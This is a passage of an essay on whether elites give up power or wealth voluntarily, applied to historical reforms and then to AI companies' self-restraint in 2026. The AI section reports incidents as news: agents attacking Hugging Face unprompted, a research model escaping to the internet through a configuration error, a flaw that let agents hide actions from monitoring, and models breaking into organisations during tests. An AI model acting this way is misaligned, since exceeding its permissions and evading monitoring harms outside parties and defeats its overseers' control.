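Acemoglu and Robinson chose most of these cases to illustrate their theory, so the table can't show how common each class is worldwide. Treisman counted cases in far more countries and attributed a much larger share of them to miscalculation. Neither the table nor his count offers much support for the idea that secure elites hand over power out of generosity. The 1832 entry is the least certain. If Osborne's criticism holds and Grey felt only a general unease about the future, the reform belongs under self-interest.

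### Did the vote make incomes more equal?

The original theory holds only if democracy delivers money to the poor, since otherwise the vote would be no better than an empty promise. Britain seems to fit the theory. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that put Britain's Gini coefficient at 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901, so inequality peaked soon after the Act of 1867.

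Those estimates are uncertain. Ansell and Samuels's figure for 1867 is 0.51, far below the 0.627 for 1871. In Germany, inequality stopped rising around 1900, nearly two decades before democracy arrived, although it fell much faster after democracy came. Industrialisation, war and the spread of schooling could each have reduced income inequality even if the vote had not been extended.

Both economists later took part in a much larger study, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013), which followed 184 countries between 1960 and 2010 and compared those that became democratic with those that didn't. In the long run, democracy was associated with tax revenue about 16% higher as a share of the economy, equivalent to a rise from 20% of national income to about 23%. More children also went to secondary school. But the researchers found no robust effect on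 inequality, though they could have missed a modest one because their data on inequality are poorer than their data on taxes. They also don't claim to have isolated what democracy causes.

They suggest several reasons why higher taxes might not reduce inequality. The middle class may control the new democracy and direct the money to itself. Democracy can also give most people access to jobs and businesses that a dictatorship had closed to them, and some then do much better than others. Inequality in South Africa rose after apartheid, for example, probably in part because incomes among black South Africans became more unequal.

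The old elite may also keep much of its actual power, as landowners did in the American South. Acemoglu and colleagues found that inequality tended to rise after democratisation where land ownership was very unequal, which they took as a sign that landowners had partly captured the new system.

Through partial capture, the elite can take back much of what it conceded by extending the vote and still avoid a revolution. In the worked example, full democracy gives each poor person a net gain of 0.9 per period, but a gain of 0.5 is enough to match what revolution offers. The elite could therefore use lobbying, friendly judges or control of the press to recover up to 44% of the redistribution, and the poor would still have been right to accept the vote.

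## When elites have parted with wealth

The right to vote gives poor people a way to get money later. Cases where elites gave up money, land and even people they claimed to own test more directly whether the powerful share what they have. Elites were under some pressure in nearly all of these cases. To judge how much the pressure mattered, we have to ask what the elite faced at the time, what it gave up and what it got in return.

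### When catastrophe did the levelling

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel attributes every major fall in inequality on record to at least one of four causes: wars that mobilised whole societies, violent revolutions, state collapse and deadly epidemics.

Most wars and revolts did little to reduce the wealth of elites. But the two world wars wiped out fortunes across the rich countries through physical destruction, inflation and very high taxes, and communist revolutionaries seized fortunes outright. When a state collapsed, the rich lost the offices and connections that had made them rich. Epidemics reduced elite wealth by making labour scarce. If an epidemic kills 30 of the 90 labourers on a lord's estate, he has the same land to farm and must compete with his neighbours for workers, so wages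 rise and rents fall. Elites often tried to stop this by decree or force, but often failed.

We can learn little about generosity from epidemics and collapses, because nobody in the elite decided to give anything up. Scheidel's claim also concerns only large reductions in inequality. If employers in one country voluntarily raised wages by a tenth, the change would be too small to count. So he may be right that only disasters have greatly reduced inequality, even if elites have made smaller sacrifices without one.

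It is hard to think of evidence from after 1945 that could refute Scheidel, because he argues that the world wars and the challenge of communism changed policy even in countries that weren't directly involved. A peaceful reform in a neutral country can therefore count as an after-effect of war. He accepts that this makes the causes difficult to separate. His best candidate for peaceful levelling is Latin America in the early 2000s, where inequality fell modestly and perhaps temporarily. He does allow for "the rarest of exceptions" at the end of his book, as quoted in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (Eaton, 2017).

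### Why wars raised taxes on the rich

The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass mobilisation explains rises like this one, because it led people to demand that the wealthy carry more of the burden. According to the political science blog Good Authority, their later work on estate taxes in 19 countries over two centuries found that mass warfare did more than the arrival of electoral democracy to make taxes progressive. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about top rates of income tax. She counted only wars in which more than 2% of the population served.

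Scheve and Stasavage think war changed which arguments about fairness could win a majority. In peacetime, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, people who believe in equal treatment can oppose higher rates for the rich, while those who think taxes should depend on ability to pay support them, because an extra dollar of tax is a smaller sacrifice for someone earning $10 million than for someone earning $10,000.

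War created an argument for taxing the rich more heavily that appeals even to people who believe in equal treatment. If the state conscripts a miner's son and leaves a factory owner at home to profit from orders for shells, it has already treated them unequally, and a higher tax on the owner compensates for this. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, supporters of progressive taxes were increasingly on the defensive as memories of the wars faded.

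These taxes don't fit neatly into any of the five classes of concession. They look like a bargain in which the poor supplied soldiers and the rich supplied money, but conscripts had no choice. Rich people also had a selfish reason to pay, since they could have lost everything in a defeat. And a majority that thought the taxes fair could impose them on rich people who never agreed to them.

Dorr and Shin (2020) favour something like this last reading in *War, inequality, and taxation*. Using data from up to 18 countries, they argue that the rich want lower taxes in wartime because they expect the war to damage their wealth, and that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the rich lack the economic resources to prevent it.

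Comparisons between countries can't show that fairness was the cause of progressive taxes, because a government that mobilises millions of men also needs money desperately. Tchaouchev (2025) makes a similar criticism in *The Costs of War* and instead tests whether the parts of Britain that lost more men in the First World War demanded progressive taxes more strongly. All these places had the same government and national debt, so neither could explain a difference between them.

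### How the House of Lords gave way

Britain's rich had begun to pay more tax before that war, after a fight in which the threat is easy to identify. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget that would fund old-age pensions and battleships by raising taxes on large incomes and inheritances and introducing a tax on increases in the value of land. By convention the House of Lords did not reject budgets, but its members included many of the country's great landowners, and it rejected this one by 350 votes to 75.

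The Liberal government called an election in January 1910 and stayed in office with Irish and Labour support. The Lords then let the budget through. The government also wanted to end the Lords' power to block laws. Before a second election that December, it secretly got King George V to promise to appoint enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives if they kept resisting. Conservative leaders learned of the promise in July 1911. In August the Lords voted by 131 to 114 to give up their veto.

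The Conservative peers would have lost more by resisting. Several hundred new Liberal peers would have ended their majority in the Lords and then abolished the veto anyway. By giving way, they kept the majority, and with it the power to delay most laws for about two years. They had defended the veto for two years and surrendered it within weeks of learning that the threat was real, although 114 of them still opposed giving way. That timing makes this an unusually clear concession under threat.

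### Owners who took payment and owners who refused

In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most British colonies and to pay the owners £20 million, about 40% of what the government spent in a year. Officials valued the roughly 800,000 enslaved people at about £45 million, using prices from the 1820s, so the owners received about 44% of that. The freed people received no compensation, and the law made most of them keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, for up to six years, although this ended early, in 1838.

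The payment to slave owners made emancipation a deal, but they were in a poor position to refuse it. Tens of thousands of enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which made slavery look expensive to defend. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the parliamentary seats that the planters and their allies had used to protect it. Parliament could have freed the slaves without the owners' consent and paid them less.

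President Lincoln made a similar offer to owners who could still refuse it. In November 1861, early in the American Civil War, he drafted a bill to end slavery gradually in Delaware, a slave state that had stayed in the Union. The federal government would pay about $719,000 for fewer than 1,800 people, or roughly $400 each. Supporters in the state legislature counted votes, found they would lose, and never introduced the bill.

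In March 1862 Lincoln extended the idea of compensating owners for emancipation to the other border states, which also allowed slavery but hadn't joined the Confederacy. He calculated that freeing everyone enslaved there and in Washington at $400 each would cost less than 87 days of war. In July he warned their congressmen that the war would wear slavery away and leave the owners with nothing, but twenty of them signed a refusal.

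Suppose an owner believes that slavery is worth V to him if it lasts, and that there is a chance z that he will lose it without payment. If he is free to refuse, he accepts a payment C only when

```
C  >  (1 - z) × V
```

If the slaveholder values each enslaved person at $500, he gains by accepting $400 once he puts z above 20%. If he values his hold over them at $1,000, because he cares about rank as well as income, he refuses until he puts z above 60%. The refusal suggests that the border states' leaders still thought slavery would probably survive, or valued it for more than the money it earned. If they expected it to survive, they were wrong. Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery before the war ended, and in December 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment freed those still enslaved in Delaware and Kentucky, in each case without paying the owners.

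Money can't have been the main issue in Delaware, where fewer than 600 people owned slaves. Many white Delawareans who owned none opposed abolition because they feared it would lead to political equality for Black people. The congressmen who refused Lincoln also complained, reasonably, that Congress had declared its willingness to help but set aside no money. This was the commitment problem in reverse, with the elite doubting the promise.

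Compensation can make a loss easier to accept, but it does little to persuade people to part with what they expect to keep. An owner who thinks the old order will last may find an offer too low even if it seems generous to an outsider who thinks that order is finished.

### Reform from above

When Tsar Alexander II decided to free Russia's serfs, peasants whom the law bound to a noble's land, most of the cost fell on the nobles. In 1856 he warned the nobles of Moscow that if they didn't abolish serfdom "from above", the serfs would sooner or later abolish it "from below". He was trying to persuade them, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger, as Grey may have had in 1832. But Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, point out that his private reactions to official reports show the same fear of revolt. He also had grounds to fear the nobles, who had murdered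 his grandfather, Paul I, in 1801, partly because Paul had decreed a minimum amount of land for serfs.

The law of 1861 was a compromise. Serfs gained personal freedom at once, but most had to buy the fields they farmed, and could do so only if the landlord agreed to sell. The state financed the purchases, and the peasants of each village were jointly responsible for repaying it over 49 years. Landlords drafted the charters that settled which land the peasants got, and many used this power to keep the most fertile fields. Peasants had refused or failed to sign about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863.

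Finkel and colleagues studied 3,615 recorded disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871. They compared serfs with peasants on state and royal land, whom the 1861 emancipation law did not directly affect. In 1861 and 1862, serfs' refusals to work, pay or accept the terms rose by 720% from the previous decade's level, while refusals among the other peasants did not change significantly. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order. In 350 of the 387 disturbances about emancipation in those two years, peasants expressed anger at its terms.

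A reform meant to prevent revolt had therefore provoked one, at least for two years. Finkel and Gehlbach, in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, explain this with a model in which people judge a reform against what the ruler promised. If local people with a stake in the old order carry out the reform, a more ambitious promise makes them do more, but they still fall short of it, and the chance of rebellion rises. Russia had too few officials and surveyors to carry out the reform without the nobles. On the five-way scale, the tsar acted under threat, while the nobles gave up their serfs in a bargain they helped write.

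Michael Albertus argues in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015) that large land reforms happen mainly when the rulers and the landowners are different people, and when no court or legislature can stop the rulers. He finds them more often in dictatorships than in democracies. After 1968, Peru's military government redistributed close to half of the country's private farmland. Few of its officers came from the great landowning families, and breaking up the estates destroyed a rival centre of power. The Nationalists who fled mainland China for Taiwan in 1949 also owned little land there, and they made the island's landlords sell to their tenants.

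These reforms are weak evidence of generosity, because the ruler gives away other people's property. But they show that a divided elite can redistribute a great deal. They also complicate the case for institutional checks, since a court that can stop a ruler from seizing his critics' houses can also stop him from giving a landlord's fields to the people who work them. Scheidel observes that land reform has reduced inequality most when it involved violence or the threat of it.

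### An income tax before democracy

Rivalry within the elite also helps explain why several countries taxed incomes before most people could vote. *The Origin of the Modern Fiscal State* (Mares and Queralt, 2013) reports that Britain adopted a permanent income tax in 1842, when about 13% of the population could vote, and Italy did so in 1864, when 8% of adults could. France, where men had gained the vote much earlier than in most of Europe, did not adopt one until 1914. Switzerland, another early democracy, had no permanent federal income tax until 1939.

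The early adopters of the income tax were places where landowners still dominated politics but industry was overtaking them. The old taxes were designed for a farm economy and barely touched factories. If a state needs another 20 million and raises the tax on land, landowners pay all of it. If it instead taxes every kind of income, and industry earns half of the total, landowners pay only 10 million. Landowners could therefore be better off with an income tax than with a higher land tax.

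In some countries, paying income tax also brought voting power. Mares and Queralt, in *Income tax is not the result of democratisation*, explain that all the early adopters of the tax except Britain tied voting rights to direct taxes, either by giving more weight to the votes of those who paid more or by requiring people to pay before they could vote. In Prussia, which weighted votes by tax paid, the lower house passed an income tax by 322 votes to 40, with the main parties of the right in favour.

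The taxes raised substantial revenue, with direct taxes rising on average from 20% to 27% of central government revenue. But the top rates never exceeded 5%, and much of the burden fell on the landowners' competitors. The taxes therefore belong under self-interest, although one part of the elite was partly taxing another. The evidence covers only 11 countries, and war also made an income tax more likely in the same data, so rivalry is at most part of the explanation.

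Brambor's *The Political Economy of Fiscal Capacity* proposes the further condition that wealthy elites backed income taxes only where rules such as unequal districts or open ballots protected their political influence. This would make sense, because a tax office is useful to whoever governs next. Officials who have learned to assess a rich man's income for a parliament of landowners that takes 5% of it can later collect 50% for a parliament that wants to fund pensions. Landowners who felt safe may have created the tax offices that later governments used to tax their descendants.

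### Factory owners who needed workers who could read

Schooling was another case in which an elite expected to gain by sharing. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that industrialists in Western Europe came to support public education for "non-altruistic" reasons. Early factories could operate with illiterate workers. In 1841 only 4.9% of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required reading. Later machinery required workers who could follow drawings and written instructions, so an owner's capital earned more when his workers had been to school.

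Owners still had a reason not to pay for schools themselves. Suppose a town has ten factories, each with 100 workers. Schooling costs 1 per worker and brings 2 in extra profit to whoever employs him. An owner who schools 100 children pays 100. If they spread evenly among the ten factories when they grow up, he employs only ten of them and makes 20 in extra profit, so he does better to let someone else pay. If a tax makes all ten owners pay 100 each, every factory gets 100 educated workers and each owner makes 200 in extra profit. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it for the benefit of others.

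Galor and Moav tested the theory on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created publicly supported secondary schools in England. Members of Parliament were more likely to vote for it if industry in their county relied more on skilled labour. This fits the theory, but those counties also had more skilled workers, who may have wanted secondary schools for their own children, so we can't tell from the vote whose wishes the members were following.

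Landowners had less to gain from schooling than industrialists did, because learning to read does little to make a farm labourer more productive. *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2008) found in American data from the early twentieth century that concentrated landownership held back spending on education. So the dispute over schools was often between two groups of rich people who used labour differently.

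The industrialists' motive lasts only as long as they need educated workers. If a new machine did most of the skilled work, so that an educated worker brought in an extra 0.5 instead of 2, each owner in the example would pay 100 to gain 50. He would then vote against the tax, even though he was no greedier than before.

### How far the record can be trusted

The concessions described so far fall roughly like this on the five-way scale:

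| Case | What the elite faced | What it got in return | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime taxes on the rich | Mass mobilisation and possible defeat | A better chance of victory | Between a bargain and a threat |
| House of Lords, 1911 | Hundreds of new peers | Its majority and a power of delay | Conceded under threat |
| British slave-owners, 1833 | Revolt and a less friendly Parliament | £20 million and several years of forced labour | Bargained for, with a threat behind it |
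| Russian nobles, 1861 | A tsar who feared revolt | Payment for land, and often the best fields | Bargained for, with a threat behind it |
| Early income taxes | Untaxed industrial rivals | A lighter share of the burden and often more political weight | Given in self-interest |
| Public schooling in England | A shortage of skilled workers | A more productive workforce | Given in self-interest |

None of the elites described here simply gave their wealth away, but that may partly reflect which events leave records. Historians are more likely to find a police report on a burned manor house than a ledger entry showing that a landlord lowered his rents. The Russian data have this problem because the interior ministry reported on the peasants to the tsar more often from 1858, and the Soviet historians who compiled the records of disturbances wanted to document a class struggle. To check whether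 this could explain their result, Finkel and colleagues used only an archive made up mostly of political police files, and separately compared only the years from 1858 to 1862. The jump in disturbances remained large in both checks.

Most historical claims about elites haven't been checked that way, so voluntary sharing is probably more common than the famous cases suggest. The bias matters less for large transfers. If a ruling class had freely given away a third of its land, deeds and tax rolls would show the change of ownership even if no chronicler thought it worth recording.

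The records can also mislead in the other direction, because people don't always write down what they fear. Galor and Moav list social control among the early reasons for public schooling, and an industrialist who spoke publicly about skills may have privately worried about riots. So if we count a concession as forced only when the records show a specific fear, we will sometimes credit an elite with more good will than it had.

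A stronger objection is that welfare states also grew in peacetime. In rich countries, public social spending rose from under a tenth of national income around 1960 to about a fifth by the 2010s. No mass war or revolution in those countries was driving the growth by then, although Scheidel could call it a late effect of earlier ones. The growth fits the idea that pressure makes elites share better than the idea that only catastrophe does, because elections and unions can apply pressure without violence. However, the size of the welfare state overstates how much the elite has given up, because taxes on ordinary wages and purchases fund much of it, and it moves money from workers to pensioners and from the healthy to the sick as well as from rich to poor.

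### Did American employers want social insurance?

Employers paid part of the cost of social insurance, and scholars disagree about whether they wanted it. Swenson (2004) notes in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* that the United States passed major social insurance laws in the 1930s without a labour movement as strong as Europe's, under Democrats who depended on money from capitalists. Sweden had the strongest social democratic labour movement in the world, yet passed its major laws over the next two decades. If pressure from workers were the main cause, one would expect Sweden to have gone first.

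Swenson argues in *Arranged Alliance* that the reformers of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, expected many businesses to support its laws once they were in force. A rule that raised every firm's labour costs would protect firms that already treated workers well from cut-throat competitors. Reformers who had seen this happen with earlier laws could discount the protests of business organisations.

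Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, warn against treating employers' support for an existing law as evidence that they originally wanted it. Employers may accept a law because they can't repeal it or because they have softened it, and the firms it hurt most may have closed. Support before a law passes can also mislead, since an employer who wants no pension law may back the cheaper of two bills once he expects one of them to pass. The same caution applies to a billionaire who endorses a mild tax while voters are considering a harsher one, as in California in 2026.

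Hacker and Pierson's evidence comes partly from the years before the Great Depression, when social policy was mostly left to the states. A state that burdened its employers risked driving them to another state, so businesses could block laws without lobbying. Most of the laws that passed were ones employers wanted or didn't mind. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents, which would replace expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. Such laws soon spread. But old-age pensions could be costly, and by 1929 only six states had pension laws, under which about 1,000 people nationwide received payments.

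The Depression moved the decision to Washington, where employers could not gain leverage by threatening to move to another state. Business was much weaker by the time Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Hacker and Pierson take this sequence as evidence that most employers gave way because they had lost the power to refuse.

The record in the states doesn't settle whether employers opposed a national pension law, because an employer could sensibly oppose a law that bound only his own state and welcome one that bound all his competitors. A leading company can reason the same way about safety rules. The best evidence would be what employers said privately about a national law before they knew one was coming. The sociologist Domhoff uses archival sources to dispute some scholars' claim that the business leaders who backed Social Security were minor figures. His argument makes it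 harder to describe business as uniformly hostile, but the support of a few prominent leaders doesn't show what thousands of other firms thought.

We can therefore attribute accident compensation to self-interest with some confidence. We can be less sure about the Social Security Act. Some large companies probably accepted it out of self-interest, because they expected it to burden their competitors more, while most of the rest probably conceded under pressure.

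## How AI developers have treated limits on their own work

AI developers are still deciding how much restraint to accept, so we can compare their decisions with what the argument predicts. For each decision, it helps to know whether the company acted alone or only if its rivals did the same, and whether the restraint was levelling or position-preserving. The argument predicts that a company that expects to win will avoid limits that would apply to it alone and reduce its lead.

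### The promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. If Anthropic had paused while its rivals continued, it could have fallen behind them.

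In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the newsletter Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

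Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead" (slowing down without falling behind) from dropping out of the race. Anthropic's new policy leaves room for burning a lead but no longer promises that the company will drop out. A company can burn a lead only for as long as the lead lasts, so the policy now promises the least caution when the race is closest. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also has the strongest reason to cut corners at that point.

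Anthropic's reason may be sound, and Gan's model supports it. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when its models were much weaker and it gave up little by keeping the promise. To an outsider, it looks as if Anthropic kept the promise only until that meant giving up a lot. Carlsmith adds that when rivals would each slow down if the other did, a company that assumes the others will race can cause them to do so.

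Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the rewrite also coincided with a Pentagon dispute that put a $200 million contract at risk, although a source told reporters the timing was unrelated. By July, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four more revisions. Some of them may have made the policy stricter, but the policy commits Anthropic to little because the company can revise it so easily.

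### Pauses after things went wrong

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its largest training run had resumed on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

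Later that month a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

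In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

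OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

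The companies did all of this without waiting for their rivals, which counts against the argument, though how much depends on what they gave up. If the leading companies are three months apart, 11 days is about an eighth of that lead. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, because rivals can sell theirs in the meantime. But that decision may still be partly self-interested, just as a carmaker gives up sales of a car with faulty brakes partly to avoid losing far more in court.

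A shortage of computing power may also have made the pauses easier. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A company in that position can serve customers with the computers it frees by pausing training. But the September pause came directly after an escape, so the shortage is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

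Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Siddiqui mentions resignations and warnings from former researchers. In July, staff published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to when he took up the phrase in September. Employees who own shares also stand to win, so their support for a slowdown is some evidence against the argument. Their influence also shows that AI companies still depend on people who can leave.

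### Money for and against regulation

While some leaders of AI companies were asking for limits, others were paying to prevent them. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two main networks in the November 2026 midterms:

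| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | The investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future's spending may not have decided the race, but a campaign like this can also frighten politicians elsewhere. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily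 Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, thought it was meant to frighten them.

If so, it didn't work everywhere. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who designed AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

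By then the industry had mostly pulled back its spending. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so open support from the industry had become a liability. The low spending in general elections also fits the weak effects that Kalla and Broockman found there. Money probably has more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

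The spending supports the claim that expected winners use their resources to weaken checks, but it also shows that they disagree with each other. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among Leading the Future's largest donors. He backed out of a further $25 million donation in September, the same month OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slower pace. His donations were personal, so we can't treat them as OpenAI's policy.

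Anthropic's funding of Public First is harder to explain with this argument, because the group wants stricter rules for Anthropic too. But Anthropic can support those rules without expecting to lose its lead if they also bind its competitors.

### State laws and the White House accord

The two networks disagree most about pre-emption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national system, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A company can have an honest reason to want this, because complying with 50 different laws is expensive. But a 2025 attempt at pre-emption would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal law. Amodei opposed it, and argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

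California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws, whereas the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Companies can lobby to change a law, but they can't rewrite it themselves the way Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

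GovAI notes that voluntary safety policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York. Such laws are less of a burden to a company that already does most of what they require, so Anthropic's support for them is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears.

A binding law can require too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He suspects that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that didn't reflect how it made decisions. An outsider would need access to the company to tell whether the report matched its decisions.

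### Whether the evaluators arrived

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, without asking rivals to go first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that it was a great idea and that "we will do the same", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

Anthropic has kept most of its promise. By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

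Those terms were apparently hard to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which gives those who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

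OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from that pledge, although Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the full version.

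Like Brazil's auditors, even evaluators with full access can only report what they find, and someone else has to act on it.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a more expensive limit. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and safety weren't good enough by January.

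Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the CEO's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. On those figures, a leader chose a restraint that narrowed its own lead, which we should rarely see if the argument is right.

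The actual cost is probably lower. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Investors don't seem to have expected much damage, since the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Other news may have moved them, though. Anthropic had already raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so the announcement could no longer reduce that sum.

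Anthropic's rivals don't appear to have waited to release new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in research on later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a new model would make this research 25% faster, a company that kept using the old one while it waited would lose a fifth of the waiting time. That is just under three days of progress for a 14-day wait, and 12 to 18 days for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more progress Anthropic would be willing to lose if its rivals had to wait too.

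A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They wanted shared standards, so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

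Sorted by who has to act and what it costs, the main decisions look like this:

| Decision | Alone, or with rivals? | Effect on the company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Makes a pause depend on its lead | Protects it |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Alone | Cost it days or weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alone | Costs it sales while rivals release models |
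| Anthropic admits evaluators | Alone | Costs it some secrecy but little time |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Alone | Could cost it nearly half of a three-month lead |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Alone | Probably costs it a few days per model |
| Amodei's proposed law | With rivals | Mostly preserves the order |
| OpenAI's shared limits | With rivals | Mostly preserve the order |

AI companies limited their own work unilaterally more than a simple version of the argument predicts. But these limits were mostly brief and easy to reverse, and the companies wanted their rivals to be bound too before they accepted larger ones.

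Neither company supports giving up superintelligent AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently banning it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but we would also predict that conclusion from someone who expects to win.

### What each explanation predicts

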